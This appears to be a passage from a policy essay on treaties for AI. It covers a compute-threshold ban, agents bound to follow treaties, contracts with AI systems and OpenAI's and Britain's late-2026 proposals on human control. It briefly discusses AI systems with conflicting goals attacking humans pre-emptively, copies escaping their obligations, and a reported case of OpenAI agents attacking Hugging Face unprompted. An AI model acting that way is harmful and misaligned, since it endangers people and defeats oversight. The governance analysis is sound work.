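The ban starts at 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure at which the EU presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The limit on unmonitored chips supports the ban by making it impractical for a developer with a small cluster to cross that threshold in secret. Sixteen H100s running efficiently would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24.

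These numbers would soon go out of date if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Suppose a model needs 10^24 operations when the agreement begins:

1. After one year, developers can match it with about 3.3 × 10^23.
2. After four years, they need 10^24 ÷ 81, or about 1.2 × 10^22.
3. A few months later, they need less than 10^22 and no longer have to ask anyone.

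The proposed agreement would ban research that would make general-purpose training much more efficient, and would provide quick ways to change its limits. A technical body would normally propose changes, and either member of the Executive Council could veto them. If delay would create a security risk, the body's director-general could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it. This procedure is much better than Agreed Statement D of the ABM Treaty, which had no interim rule on testing.

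The emergency power is still unclear on two points. The draft does not specify whether the director-general could issue the same order again on the thirty-first day. Its wording permits this, but repeated renewals would defeat the purpose of requiring approval. The condition about security risks also suggests that the power is mainly for tightening limits, although the text refers only to "changes". Adding a sentence on each point now would be easier than agreeing on one during an emergency.

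The draft's most original way of dealing with unforeseen developments is its list of approved techniques. A developer could not use a new technique in a medium-sized training run until officials had approved it. Leaving a technique off this list would therefore delay progress rather than let a danger through, as an omission from a company's list of dangers can. Useful inventions would wait too, although officials could make exceptions for work such as medical technology.

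The draft is weaker on models that already exist. It mostly leaves people free to run them because, Scher and colleagues explain, in August 2025 such models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence very much. That has become harder to believe since Anthropic's technical staff estimated how much more productive Claude Mythos Preview made them. Scher and colleagues had warned that once developers had trained a model with that ability, governments would also need to control how people used it. A government adopting their text in December 2026 would have to write many of those rules itself.

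### When the regulated system can read

Unlike a missile, an AI agent may have to interpret a treaty while it works. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes that a government deploy agents that generally follow its instructions but refuse any action that would break a particular treaty. If other governments could verify that the agents worked this way, their inspections would not need to be as intrusive, because the agents would prevent many violations.

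The proposal covers only agents that governments deploy, and leaves private companies' agents for later work. It also does not treat an agent as a legal person with duties of its own. The article argues that legal personhood is unnecessary and possibly counterproductive, and that an agent's acts should count as acts of the government that deployed it. This seems right, since a government could otherwise blame its software for a violation.

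The difficult question is who would decide what the treaty means. According to the article, the agents could apply the Vienna Convention's rules, or the parties could write special rules of interpretation and set up a body to settle disputes.

The dispute over the ABM Treaty shows why the first option might not be enough. Suppose both governments had used such agents in 1985, and an American official had asked one to plan a laser test in space. An agent trained on Abraham Sofaer's analysis might have agreed, while one trained on Sam Nunn's would have refused. Both could have cited the Vienna Convention. Whoever trained the agent would have strongly influenced its answer, and the other government might not have learned that answer until the test took place.

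The parties could reduce this problem by agreeing on how agents should handle unclear cases. For example, they could require an agent to stop and refer such cases to a joint body. This would be safe for a weapons test that can wait six months, but it would work badly for an agent defending a network, because an attacker could try to create unclear cases to make it stop.

Developers are also teaching their models how to interpret instructions in general. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave. According to CNA, the document is now founded on faithfulness to human intent, so a model should work out what people intend and value instead of following their instructions literally. OpenAI said its current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

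This purposive approach to reading can keep a model from following the letter of a rule but missing its point, as the magistrates did in the case of the towed chicken coop. But a treaty has several authors, and an agent usually works for one of them. If the agent follows the intent of the official instructing it, it may adopt whatever reading that official finds convenient. To follow the treaty, the agent would have to look for the parties' shared intention and keep to it even when its own government had changed its mind.

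Nobody had asked OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face in the July incident. Arms control lawyers can usually assume that a government that builds a forbidden weapon chose to do so, or at least failed to stop someone who did. AI agents, however, may violate an agreement even when everyone involved wants to comply. A ban on giving forbidden orders would not cover such a violation, so a treaty would also need rules on prevention and on who pays for the damage.

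### Agreements with an AI

Some writers would let AI systems make agreements for themselves. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), argue that humans and advanced AI systems with conflicting goals could end up in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side has a reason to attack first. They propose giving the systems rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, which companies already have. Their main concern is human safety, and they think giving AI systems a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to prevent conflict.

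Suppose peace is worth 3 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth 5 to the attacker and 0 to the victim, and open conflict is worth 1 to each. Attacking is the better choice whatever the other side does, because 5 is more than 3 and 1 is more than 0. So both sides attack and end up with 1 each.

Suppose the two sides trade, and trade is worth an extra *T* to each for as long as peace lasts. If *T* is greater than 2, then 3 + *T* is greater than 5, and neither side gains by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, so trade makes a stable peace possible without guaranteeing it. The argument becomes weaker if AI systems no longer need anything people can sell them, because *T* would then be small.

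An AI system might be able to copy itself and leave its debts with the original, which a person cannot do. If one of a thousand running copies of a model signs a contract, it is unclear whether the other 999 must keep it. Punishing one copy may also have little effect on a system whose goals depend on what the other copies achieve.

It is also hard to say who the AI party to an agreement is. It could be the model's weights, one running copy, or the character that users talk to. Further training by the developer may also remove the goals that made the bargain attractive to the model. Law has dealt with some similar problems. Registered companies keep their debts when all their staff change, and other states let Russia take the Soviet Union's seat on the Security Council without amending the UN Charter. A register could link an AI system to particular weights and a sum of money held as security.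 That would help with debts, but the other party still would not know whether a retrained model intended to keep its word.

The strongest objection is about consent. A developer can train a model to accept almost any terms, and can delete it if it refuses. The Vienna Convention makes a treaty void if one state obtained it by threatening illegal force, and an agreement is at least as suspect when the party that wrote it also shaped what the other party wants. Parents shape their children's wishes too, but not normally to make them accept a contract the parents have already written.

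Salib and Goldstein could answer that their argument depends on incentives, so it does not require fair consent. That answer works only for a system whose goals its developer failed to control. A developer that could reliably train a model to keep a bargain could probably also train it not to attack anyone. And if the developer does not know the model's goals, it will struggle to decide what to offer. Legal rights might still make conflict less likely, but they would be an uncertain substitute for finding out a system's goals.

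### The proposals of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed that AI developers adopt shared standards for superintelligence. It suggested "evolving limits" on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and a series of capability thresholds that a developer could pass only after showing that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model.

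OpenAI wants to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model gave to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. If that probability rose to one half, its perplexity would fall to 2. OpenAI calls this its closest approximation of a model's IQ, and would use it alongside other tests.

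A more efficient training method would not make a perplexity threshold out of date, as it could the limits in the MIRI draft. A perplexity threshold also does not depend on anyone having foreseen a particular danger. But the score depends on the test text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so developers would need a common test. Two models with the same score could also differ greatly in ability, for example if one had been trained much more on hacking or was given more time to reason. A shared standard would still need separate tests for such abilities.

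OpenAI accepts that interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment", but does not say who should exercise it. If each developer decides for itself whether its safeguards are sufficient, the standards will share the weakness of the company frameworks they are meant to improve on. OpenAI also wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control, and called this a commitment that every leading developer should make. Unlike France, which had named the tests that would be its last, OpenAI did not name any model it would refuse to build, so it would be hard to show that it had broken this commitment.

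OpenAI published its own perplexity results over time, though it considers them commercially sensitive. Competitors can now compare their models with OpenAI's figures, which is more useful than another statement of principle.

On the same day, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office, Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. The G20 includes both the United States and China, whose agreement the MIRI draft would require. But its members normally issue political declarations, which are not legally binding. Burnham also did not say in his announcement who would carry out the independent checks.

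Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated these principles should come before a British AI bill. Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on the day it opened for signature, and could already help bring that treaty into force by ratifying it.
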